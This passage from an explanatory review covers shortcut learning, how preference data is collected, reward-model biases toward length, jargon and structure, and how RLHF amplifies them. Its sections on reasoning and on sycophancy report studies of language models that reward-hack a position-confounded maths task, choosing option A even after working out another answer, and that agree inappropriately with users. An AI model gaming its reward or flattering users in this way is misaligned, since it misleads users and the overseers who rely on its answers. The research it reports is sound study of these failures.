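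The amount of training data was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.41 on UrbanCars. This is consistent with the pear example because the models learned from large web collections, not the benchmarks' own images. A larger web collection may include more cars in unusual places. Models trained on one carefully filtered dataset averaged 79% on UrbanCars, compared with 54% for an unfiltered one of similar size. The filtered dataset also had other enhancements, though Sarridis and colleagues attribute the gap to curation alone.

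Greater size has not removed the problem in models that answer questions about images either. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 of these models on 124 misleading patterns found in real images, and even the strongest often relied on them. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examined 375 cases, a minority of all comparisons, in which a larger model did worse than a smaller one. Asking for step-by-step reasoning recovered 43.5% of the questions that the larger models had lost, but in about a quarter of the cases the larger model still did clearly worse. Shortcuts are only one possible cause of these results.

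Marty and colleagues argue that pretraining on broad data should help, because a model that has already learned complex features needs fewer new bits to use them. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) found that larger models were generally more robust when they also had suitable pretraining and balanced classes.

Later training on a narrower dataset can still introduce an artifact. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that the training updates cannot separate what makes a task learnable from what only correlates with it. The harm to accuracy varies and can be small. In one instruction-following task in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025), average accuracy for one training method fell only from 40% to 37% when the share of examples with a misleading pattern rose from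 10% to 90%.

### Reasoning

A model can use reasoning to work out the intended answer, but training may reward only the final choice. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models on multiple-choice maths questions whose correct answer was always option A. As with Clever Hans, the models were rewarded only for correct answers. The researchers then tested the models on questions with the options shuffled.

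Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time and got 31% of questions right, compared with 82% after the same training with shuffled options. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time, while larger Qwen models mostly did not develop this habit. The models often reached the correct number in their written reasoning and still chose A. For Qwen2.5-3B, an automatic check of the numbers found this on 19% of questions and a language model acting as judge found it on 66%, so the true rate is uncertain. In the early stages of training, the models had to answer without reasoning or before it, which may have encouraged the habit. The habit also carried over to a small general-knowledge test, where Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A on 77% of questions, up from 27%.

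A model that reasons in internal vectors instead of words can be just as vulnerable to artifacts. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) studied one such model. After training on questions with a planted clue, the model scored nearly 100% when the clue pointed to the right answer, 13% without the clue, and almost 0% when the clue pointed to a wrong answer. When trained without planted clues, it scored a little above 60% in all three conditions.

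Longer reasoning does not reliably help. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave models a grade-prediction task that included misleading features. With more reasoning, some models shifted from sensible assumptions to relying on plausible but irrelevant features. Giving them a few solved examples largely corrected this, presumably because the examples showed which features mattered.

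Training on written reasoning has worked better, though not for every model. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), this training reduced one kind of shortcut in three of four model families. In the best case, the shortcut's share of positive answers fell from 65% to 26%. In the fourth family, Gemma, it rose from 2% to 4%.

Whether a model picks up an artifact also depends on what it is learning at the time. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained an agent that could search the web or run code. During training, some factual questions carried a meaningless tag, which later caused the agent to make needless searches when it appeared on maths problems. Tags added to maths questions had little effect on the agent's use of code. Its maths had hardly improved during training, which may be why it did not learn to associate those tags with running code.

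### When relying on an artifact is harmless

In the 90/80 example, the model's accuracy always equals the share of photographs in which the shadows match the label. The skin alone gives 80%, so relying on the shadows improves average accuracy where they match more than 80% of the time and lowers it where they match less often. For the biologist with the ten camera traps, the match rate may stay safely above 80% as long as the animals and cameras do not change. *Gradient Starvation* notes that ignoring weaker features can also prevent overfitting in such cases.

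A model can be accurate on average and still fail on particular cases. The pear model is 90% accurate, but it gets all 100 pears with misleading shadows wrong, when the skin alone would have got 80 of them right. That may be acceptable for sorting fruit but not for diagnosing patients whose scans came from an unusual machine. But removing a feature like the shadow can raise overall error, and can help some groups while making predictions worse for others, as *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) shows.

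A shortcut can add to a model's use of the intended evidence or replace some of it. *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined models that learned to answer questions about videos partly from the text. On SSv2, a video dataset, seeing the video helped the models more after training than before, so they were using the shortcut alongside the video. On a question format not in the training data, the shortcut replaced some of the models' use of the video without improving accuracy.

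## How the way feedback is collected shapes preference data

To collect preference data, a developer needs prompts, responses to compare, and raters who know what they are being asked to choose. Each can create a link between some feature of a response and the chance that raters prefer it.

### Three parts of a comparison

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, write the process as a product of three probabilities:

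Pr(p, r_A, r_B, y) = Pr(p) × Pr(r_A, r_B | p) × Pr(y | r_A, r_B, p)

Here p is the prompt, r_A and r_B are the two responses, and y is the label, which is 1 if the rater prefers A and 0 if the rater prefers B. The first term describes which prompts come up, and the second describes which responses a rater compares for a given prompt. The third describes how raters choose, which depends on who they are and what instructions they have.

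Suppose a developer has raters compare responses from two models, and the better-informed model also happens to use headings. Raters who care only about the information will mostly pick the responses with headings. Headings will then predict the preference label because of which models supplied the responses, even if no rater likes headings.

### Responses that no rater could choose

A dataset can record a preference only if the responses people choose between differ in the relevant way. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people want a reply that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. If the model almost always writes secular replies, both groups will usually have only those to choose from, and their choices cannot show this difference.

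To find out how common this is, the team surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday prompts, participants chose among four responses, including two that expressed opposite values and one that was balanced. The main values came from two scales used in international research, one running from traditional to secular and the other from an emphasis on security to an emphasis on self-expression. People in every country were spread widely over both scales. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their scores were at the secular and self-expressive ends, in a range that covered only 41% of the people's scores.

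Drawing several responses from the same model did not help much, since on average only 15% of sets of four contained even one response with traditional values. The share rose to 60% when the team had a model write all four together, using the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values". These shares are approximate because another language model judged which values each response expressed, and it was right on 80% to 91% of responses with known labels. Zhang and colleagues used this way of generating responses to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by raters in the five countries.

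### Finding the features in a dataset

Movva and colleagues' method, known as WIMHF after the title of their paper, looks for the ways in which the responses in a dataset differ, without a list of features chosen in advance. It first converts each response into an embedding, a vector that represents the text's meaning, and subtracts one from the other:

e_Δ = e(r_A) − e(r_B)

The result contains information about how the responses differ, but people cannot read it. The next step uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network that describes each vector with a few features from a fixed list. It learns the list by learning to rebuild the original vectors from these short descriptions. Here the list had 32 features, and about four were active for a typical pair. For example, if a feature corresponded to emojis, a positive value would mean that response A had more of them, a negative value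 that B had more, and zero that the two did not differ in this way.

A language model then reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes the difference in words. To check the description, a second model uses it to judge 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if those judgements correlate with its actual values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features in each dataset passed.

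None of these steps uses the raters' choices. They identify a dataset's *measurable preferences*, the differences that raters had a chance to choose between. The last step finds the *expressed preferences*, the differences that predict which response won. For each feature j, the researchers fit a regression:

Pr(y = 1) = σ(α + βⱼzⱼ + γℓ)

In this formula, zⱼ is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and σ is the function from the reward-model formula. The training data determines α, βⱼ and γ. Including ℓ prevents the effect of length from being attributed to a feature just because responses with that feature tend to be longer.

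The researchers report each effect as a change in win rate, which compares pairs where A has more of the feature with pairs where B does. They put the responses in random order, so a change of −30 points means that the response with the feature wins about 35% of the time and the other wins about 65%. These are some of the effects:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
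| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
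| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, is a public website where people vote for the model answers they prefer. HH-RLHF is a dataset that Anthropic collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant.

These features explain some datasets much better than others. On LMArena, they predicted raters' choices with an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.72 for a reward model trained on the same data. On HH-RLHF, the figures were 0.59 and 0.79, so the features miss most of what a reward model can learn from that dataset. A feature that predicts choices also may not be the reason for them, as with the headings in the example above. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can still learn to rely on such a feature.

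### The same instruction with different responses

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had 1,500 people talk to 21 language models and rate the responses. They asked each participant for two conversations on any subject, two about something that reflected the participant's values, and two about something controversial. The type of conversation clearly affected what people wrote about.

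Participants rated up to four responses from different models to each opening prompt, using a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and no guidelines about what makes a response good. The models were instructed to stay within 50 words, partly so that length would not influence the ratings. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two responses at each turn. These resembled each other more than the opening responses did, so a participant's first choice limited what the later comparisons could measure.

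PRISM and Community Alignment both asked raters to start conversations about their values, but WIMHF found different kinds of features in the two datasets. PRISM's responses differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with a topic such as abortion. Community Alignment's differed more in content, such as whether they discussed social justice or gave practical steps. Movva and colleagues think this is because PRISM took responses from many models independently, while Community Alignment had one model write four diverse responses together. Zhang and colleagues' results make this explanation plausible. But PRISM also asked raters for controversial topics, which models may be more likely to decline to discuss, so its prompts could explain part of the difference.

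Instructing the model to express diverse values also seems to have created an artifact in Community Alignment. Responses that emphasised sustainability did very badly, although 75% of the raters described themselves as politically left or centre. Movva and colleagues read examples and found that sustainability had little to do with the prompts. The model probably brought it up because of its instructions. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to give low scores to any mention of sustainability, even in answer to a question about sustainable farming.

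### Refusals and relabelling

In LMArena, refusing a request affected votes more than any other feature. In the pairs where Movva and colleagues found this effect strongest, one model had rightly refused a toxic request, the other had often produced unsafe content, and voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe response. Avoiding sexual descriptions also put a response at a 14-point disadvantage, which stayed the same when the researchers left out pairs with an explicit refusal. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, responses that went along with violent or illegal requests tended to lose.

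One possible reason is that LMArena's voters judge answers to their own prompts, so someone who asks for toxic content also decides whether a refusal is a good answer. The crowdworkers who rated HH-RLHF were only acting as users. The datasets also conflict on more harmless matters. For example, flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Developers often combine several preference datasets, so they may train a model on contradictory signals without knowing it.

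Movva and colleagues tested whether relabelling could make LMArena's data safer. They first trained a small reward model on the original data. It scored 8.9% on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a test for reward models on which guessing scores 25%, so it usually preferred an unsafe answer. They then swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest. A model trained on the changed data scored 46.2%, with no measurable loss in its other abilities.

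The same swap changed the leaderboard scores of 16 of 30 language models by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Swapping these labels replaces an accurate record of what people chose with what the developers think they should have chosen, whereas correcting a mislabelled pear fixes an error. Swapping is easy to defend when the alternative is unsafe content, but harder when the disagreement is about tone or politics.

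Raters also disagree within a single dataset. Community Alignment's raters strongly preferred lists to paragraphs on average, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs. This preference varied with age, gender and education, and reactions to cultural or spiritual reflections varied with political views, so a different mix of raters could have produced different labels.

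### Whether raters reward agreement

Language models are often sycophantic: they agree with users or flatter them instead of correcting them. A common explanation is that raters prefer responses that agree with the user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta tested this on HH-RLHF, LMArena and Community Alignment in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user made a claim, which left 41,783 graded instances.

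A language model labelled each claim as valid, invalid, contested or one of several other types. It also scored each response from 0 (a strong challenge to the claim) to 6 (explicit validation). If S⁺ is the score of the response that the rater preferred and S⁻ is the score of the other, the agreement margin is

Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) − Pr(S⁺ < S⁻).

The last column below leaves out ties and gives the share of the remaining comparisons that the more agreeable response won.

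| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Margin | Wins for the more agreeable response, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points | 59% |
| LMArena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

Raters in all three datasets slightly preferred the more agreeable response. HH-RLHF and LMArena have the same win rate when ties are excluded, so their margins differ only because LMArena's responses were more often equally agreeable. Community Alignment had the most ties, perhaps because one model wrote all four responses, but its raters also preferred agreement less when the responses differed.

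The results vary much more by type of claim. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the margin was +23.4 points in LMArena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. For valid factual claims, it was +14.2, +14.5 and +4.1, respectively. Some of these groups may contain only a little over 100 comparisons. In a group that small, chance could easily produce a margin of −2.3 but would be unlikely to produce one of +23.4.

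LMArena's voters also did not reward agreement with invalid claims when the user had invited criticism, where the margin was −3.5 points. The grader also counted how often responses agreed when they should not have. Across each whole dataset, preferred responses did this slightly more often than the others, by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in LMArena and 0.1 in Community Alignment.

The overall margin was also positive in every dataset when two other language models did the grading. But the graders often disagreed about individual pairs. Their agreement beyond chance on which response was more agreeable was only 0.29 to 0.41, where 1 is perfect. The overall direction is therefore more reliable than the figure for any one type of claim.

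### What differs between the datasets

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the collection protocols account for some of these differences. A voter on LMArena may pick the answer they like, while a rater for Community Alignment may think more about values. This explanation is reasonable, but comparing the datasets cannot establish it, because all three terms of the factorisation differ between them.

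LMArena had the largest share of users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. About 86% of its examples contained a factual claim, compared with 59% in Community Alignment, which had more claims about morals and about the users themselves. The responses and raters also came from different sources. The researchers could rule out language as the main explanation because Community Alignment's margin was still only +0.7 points on its English examples alone.

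The comparisons of refusals in LMArena and HH-RLHF have the same limitation. To isolate the effect of instructions, researchers would have to show the same responses to similar raters under different instructions, a design that a later section describes.

### Agreement that wins for good reasons

Raters are often right to prefer answers that agree with the user, because users are often right. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a model trained on data full of valid claims can still learn a general link between agreement and reward.

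Suppose a dataset has 1,000 comparisons, each between a response that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. The user is right in 800 of them, and raters choose the agreeing response in 720 of those. The user is wrong in the other 200, and raters choose the correction in 140. Raters usually choose the accurate response in both groups, but the agreeing response still wins 780 of the 1,000 comparisons.

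A reward model that could always identify whether the user was right would predict 86% of the choices by favouring the accurate response. If it were correct about this only 70% of the time, it would classify the user as wrong in 380 comparisons. The user would actually be right in 240 of these, and the response that agreed with the user would have been chosen in 258. The model would therefore predict best by always favouring agreement, even when it classified the user as wrong. As in the examples of the shadows and the blurred pears, it would be using the more reliable clue, which here is agreement with the user.

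Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the labels but did not train a model on them, so their study does not show how often this happens. The next section covers how such patterns affect reward models.

An earlier study had found signs of a general preference for agreement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 comparisons from the part of HH-RLHF that deals with helpfulness. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, polite or in line with the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a model of the raters' choices:

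Pr(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ αᵢφᵢ)

Here φᵢ is +1 if response A has more of feature i, −1 if B does and 0 if neither does, and αᵢ is the feature's effect. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices left out of its training data, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though in some versions of the analysis an authoritative tone was more predictive. Truthful responses also won more often. Each feature changed the chance of winning by at most about 6 percentage points.

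This formula gives agreement the same weight whether the user is right or wrong, so it cannot show which cases the effect comes from. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results for HH-RLHF, the agreement margin among users open to criticism was +13.9 points for valid claims and +6.7 for invalid ones. The two studies are therefore compatible, as HH-RLHF's raters leaned towards agreement in both cases, but more strongly when the user was right.

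Raters may also choose a sycophantic response because they don't know that it is wrong. Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers pairs of responses to common misconceptions, in which one response persuasively agreed with the misconception and the other explained the error. The crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions and were not allowed to look anything up. They usually preferred the truthful response, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The test was demanding because the researchers had used a preference model to pick the most convincing of 4,096 sycophantic responses. Letting raters check facts could change the labels even if the raters' values stayed the same.

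### Instructions for an AI judge

Developers also use language models in place of human raters, which makes it easier to change only the instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for 20 desirable values, such as empathy and supportiveness. Some of these instructions equated the value with agreement. For example, those for social harmony favoured responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the researchers also used instructions that prioritised its opposite, such as honest criticism in place of supportiveness.

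The researchers trained a separate copy of a small Llama model under each set of instructions, using the same prompts and the same judge, then tested the copies on 3,328 messages, none of which contained a valid claim. The copies trained to show the 20 values agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time on average, compared with 36.93% for those trained on the opposites, a gap of 2.95 points. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values and grew as training continued. A copy trained with neutral instructions scored 37.89%, so instructions that called for more criticism lowered the rate by only about one point.

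The researchers had chosen these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. When they repeated the experiment with 20 values picked at random, some raised the rate of inappropriate agreement and others lowered it. The experiment shows that a judge's instructions can make a model more sycophantic, but not how often this happens in practice.

A model can also become more sycophantic without further training. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short profile of the user just before the user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by 6.97 points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and a long conversation between the profile and the message weakened the effect. The profiles were artificial and probably revealed more than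 real ones would, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use. Still, when an assistant stores information about its users, its sycophancy may come partly from that information, as well as from the preferences it was trained on.

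## How reward models exaggerate patterns in preference data

Preference data often contains slight patterns, such as longer answers winning a little more than half the time. Reward models trained on this data can favour the same features much more strongly, partly because of how they turn choices into scores.

The earlier formula for predicting a rater's choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. It gives the rater's choice a probability of σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where y_c is the chosen response and y_r is the rejected one. Training adjusts the scores to lower the loss, which is the negative logarithm of this probability. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tried seven other losses on the same data, and none gave a better overall result.

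### How an accompanying feature earns reward

Suppose a rater compares two answers to a question about tax. One is correct and has headings, and the other is wrong and has none. The rater picks the first because it is correct. Let the reward model be very simple:

r = a × (1 if correct) + h × (1 if it has headings)

Both weights start at 0, so both answers score 0 and the model gives the rater's choice a probability of 50%. A training step raises each weight by the step size × (1 − that probability) × the difference between the two answers on that feature. The answers differ by 1 on both features, so with a step size of 1, *a* and *h* both rise to 0.5. The model now gives the rater's choice a probability of 73%, but it also gives a wrong answer with headings the same score as a correct answer without them.

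Pairs in which the better answer has no headings would lower *h* again. If such pairs are rare, or if the model often can't identify the correct answer, headings keep some of their weight, as the shadows did in the pear example.

A reward model can also turn a slight tendency into a fixed rule. Suppose raters choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 55.7% of the time. A reward model that predicts this rate exactly will score the longer answer higher every time, by ln(0.557/0.443), or 0.23 points. Several of the studies below count how often a model scores one response above another, and this count can look extreme even when the difference in scores is small.

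*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) describes an extreme case of a feature that accompanies preferred responses. When the researchers re-ran an earlier method for modelling people's different preferences, they found that a formatting difference revealed the preferred response in every pair. The held-out pairs had the same difference, so accuracy on them was about 98%. After the researchers corrected the procedure, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than that of the reward model they had started from.

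### Longer answers

Length was the first such pattern researchers studied closely. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets and measured how closely the scores correlated with length among eight responses to the same prompt. They then removed preference pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often, and retrained the models.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Longer response preferred | Correlation of score with length | After balancing |
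|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human raters | 55.7% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack | Upvotes on technical answers | 59.6% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | Prompts asking a model for good or bad answers | 63.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

On WebGPT, always choosing the longer response would match the raters only slightly more often than guessing, but length accounted for about half of the variation in the reward model's scores (a correlation of 0.72). This comparison somewhat overstates how much more closely the model tracked length than the raters did, because chance affects individual choices much more than it affects a model's scores.

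Balancing removed the correlation on two of the datasets. On WebGPT, it also cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, so the model had learned little else that was useful. On RLCD, the correlation barely changed, which suggests that an imbalance in the number of wins was not the only cause.

The researchers also tracked the models' confidence in each pair during training, and for most pairs it stayed near zero. The confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favored the longer answer. Singhal and colleagues think that a small set of easy pairs, in which the longer answer won, had a disproportionate effect on training.

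They also trained language models with a reward based only on length, to see how much the learned reward added. On WebGPT, the model trained this way beat its starting point in 56% of comparisons, against 58% with the learned reward. On RLCD, it won 64% with the length-only reward and 63% with the learned one. Language models judged these comparisons, and they may favour long answers.

Developers have known about length bias for years, but in *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) still found it in five high-quality reward models, along with biases towards sycophancy and overconfidence. They also found biases related to answer order and to the styles of particular language models.

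### Five features, one at a time

Longer answers often contain more information, so a correlation between length and reward does not prove that the reward model is faulty. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore compared responses that differed, as far as possible, in only one feature. They studied length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

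For each question, GPT-4o first wrote an ordinary answer. It then rewrote the answer to add the feature, and rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions rather than using the original, so that any traces left by rewriting would appear in both responses. In one of the paper's examples, a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure becomes a passage that begins "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis".

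Each feature had 100 pairs. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the team generated questions that expressed an opinion, and for vagueness it used questions about language-processing research. Three people voted on each pair, and the majority's choice counted as the human preference. The researchers tested four reward models, two built on Gemma and two on Llama. They also tested three language models acting as judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

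People chose the longer response in 33.7% of pairs, while the reward models gave it the higher score in 60.1%. For jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. The reward models scored the structured response higher in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people chose it. People chose the more sycophantic response in about 50% of pairs, and the reward models chose it slightly less often. The language-model judges chose it in roughly 75% to 85%.

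On average across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. The paper describes the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences, but the difference in sign matters more. If a reward model had only exaggerated people's preferences, it would have chosen the longer response in fewer than 33.7% of pairs.

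The reward models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs overall. Even an ideal model would disagree on some, because the voters often disagreed with each other. The paper measures their agreement by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Three people flipping coins would average 75% on this measure, and the voters averaged 72% for length and 74% for sycophancy. The majority's choice on any one of those pairs may therefore depend heavily on chance, though the overall shares are more reliable.

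To find where the models' preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork dataset, on which all four reward models had trained. When only one response in a pair was structured, it was the preferred one 65.5% of the time. The equivalent figure for jargon was 54.4%. The pattern for structure matches both the models' choices and people's. The pattern for jargon is much weaker, and it conflicts with what people chose in the controlled pairs. The researchers suggest that jargon may be more noticeable when little else differs between two responses.

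### Teaching the models to mark the features down

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to repair the reward models. They took Skywork pairs in which neither response had a given feature and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response. In the tax example, this would mean adding headings to a wrong answer that had lost to a correct one without headings, which lowers *h*. They trained the models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs for each feature, sometimes with extra examples from Chatbot Arena.

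Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The average hides large differences between the features:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 points | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
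| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only the improvements on vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance would explain. Three of the paper's own authors cast the human votes on vagueness because the questions needed expert knowledge, so the largest improvement is also the least independently checked. Disagreement on structure and sycophancy may have risen because the models had not favoured those features more than people did, and the new pairs trained them to mark the features down anyway. A later section covers the same kind of overcorrection for length.

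### Who labelled the training data

People labelled only a small part of the Skywork data, although Bharadwaj and colleagues describe its winning responses as chosen by humans. According to Liu and colleagues, who assembled the dataset, another reward model called ArmoRM picked the winner in 59,539 of the 81,973 pairs, or 73%. GPT-4 labelled 8,504 pairs, and people rated the responses in 7,221, which came from a dataset called HelpSteer2.

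Liu and colleagues also list human annotators for the remaining 6,709 pairs, which came from the training part of a safety dataset, WildGuardMix, but that entry is doubtful. Rao, Han and colleagues, who built WildGuardMix, used GPT-4 to check the labels of the machine-written responses in that part and had people audit a sample of 500 items (*WildGuard*, 2024). Liu and colleagues then made the pairs by a rule that prefers a refusal if the request is harmful and an answer if it is harmless. It seems nobody compared the two responses in each pair. This leaves about 9% of the dataset with preferences that clearly came from people. The four reward models used a later version that leaves out about 5,000 ArmoRM pairs that overlapped with RewardBench, but this changes the shares very little.

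The way ArmoRM's pairs were built could also strengthen its leanings. A Llama model had written five responses to each prompt, and the ones ArmoRM scored highest and lowest became the winner and loser. If ArmoRM gives lists a small bonus, lists will tend to win more reliably in these pairs than in pairs picked at random. Liu and colleagues noticed one questionable leaning. ArmoRM often scored responses from a small Llama model higher than those from much larger ones, so they subtracted 0.1 from the small model's scores by hand.

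The figures of 65.5% and 54.4% therefore probably reflect ArmoRM's preferences more than people's. Where the four reward models disagree with people, they may have exaggerated a pattern in human choices or accurately learned labels that people would not have given. The study can't show which happened. WebGPT is better evidence of exaggeration because human raters supplied its labels.

Newer datasets are far larger. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used 26 million pairs, far too many for people to compare one by one.

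### What comes from the base model

Some of a reward model's preferences may not come from preference data. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model by replacing its last layer with one that outputs a score. When training on preference data begins, the other layers still contain what the language model learned in pretraining.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for biases left over from pretraining with a method from their earlier paper, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025). They gave a reward model a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every word and word fragment in its vocabulary as the answer. The earlier study tested two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built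 on Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

The 2026 study tested ten leading reward models on 54 versions of such prompts. Models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher than models built on Gemma did, and the Gemma models ranked words about relationships higher. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. Before any reward training, the language models showed the same split in the probabilities they gave these words.

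To test the cause, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. On 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. Training on around 100,000 pairs from another dataset mostly removed it. When they added Qwen as a third base model, its gap with the other two remained even after 100,000 pairs. The study covers only one-word answers, so it does not show how much these differences affect the scores of ordinary responses.

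*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models inherit a preference from their base models when judging full-length responses. Its researchers had reward models rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models built on the same base model ranked answers from that model, or a close relative, slightly higher than other reward models did. The difference remained among reward models with the same training data.

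*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that the data matters more. The researchers trained reward models on Reddit comments, with upvotes as the preferences, and then had them compare two copies of the same answer, one of which began with a short statement of identity. A model trained on legal advice preferred the copy beginning "I am a woman" 98.8% of the time. A small but constant bonus for the prefix could produce that figure, so the effect on accuracy is more informative. The model normally picked the better of two different comments 79% of the time, but only 61% of the time when just the worse comment had the prefix.

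Kumar and colleagues repeated the test with seven base models. Before reward training, the models preferred different prefixes. Flan-T5, for example, favoured "white" over "hispanic", and Falcon did the opposite. After training on the same Reddit data, their preferences became similar, and they consistently favoured "woman" over "man". Training on HH-RLHF, whose responses come from language models, produced a different pattern, in which answers without any prefix usually won. The test shows that a reward model is sensitive to such statements, but not how it would treat different groups of users, because people rarely talk to a chatbot this way and the prefixes were attached to the answers.

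The results may differ because preference data overrides the base model's leanings only on features the data contains enough evidence about, though neither study tested this explanation. Reddit comments are often personal, so upvotes may contain a lot of evidence about how readers react when someone introduces themselves. Few comparisons in a general dataset depend on whether a response emphasizes freedom or love, so more of the base model's leanings would remain there.

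Reward models also differ in whose opinions they favour. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared reward models' scores for answers to survey questions with the answers of different social groups. How closely they matched varied more between reward models than between groups, though the models consistently favoured some groups' opinions over others. Reward models differ in both their base model and their training data, so this comparison cannot show which is responsible.

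The same uncertainty applies to the preferences for length, jargon and vagueness that Bharadwaj and colleagues found. They mostly report averages over the Gemma and Llama models, which hide any difference between the two families. Two of the four models also belong to a series that, according to Christian and colleagues, was trained on another 632,000 pairs. The search for patterns in the Skywork data did not cover those pairs. A clearer test would be to train several base models on the same responses, once with labels from ArmoRM and once with labels from people, and then repeat the controlled comparisons.

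## How optimising the reward turns artifacts into behaviour and values

A reward model only scores answers. Its biases affect users when developers train a language model (the policy) to score well. This training can turn the reward model's slight preference for some feature into the policy's near-constant use of it.

### How a small lead grows

Developers usually limit how far the policy can go in pursuit of reward. They penalise it for moving away from the *base policy*, which is the model as it was before this stage of training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this standard objective, which for each prompt is to maximise

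average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base).

Here π is the policy in training, and KL measures how far its responses have shifted from those of the base policy. The number β sets the pressure to score well, since a larger β makes the penalty smaller. The policy that does best on this objective has a simple form:

π_β(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x),

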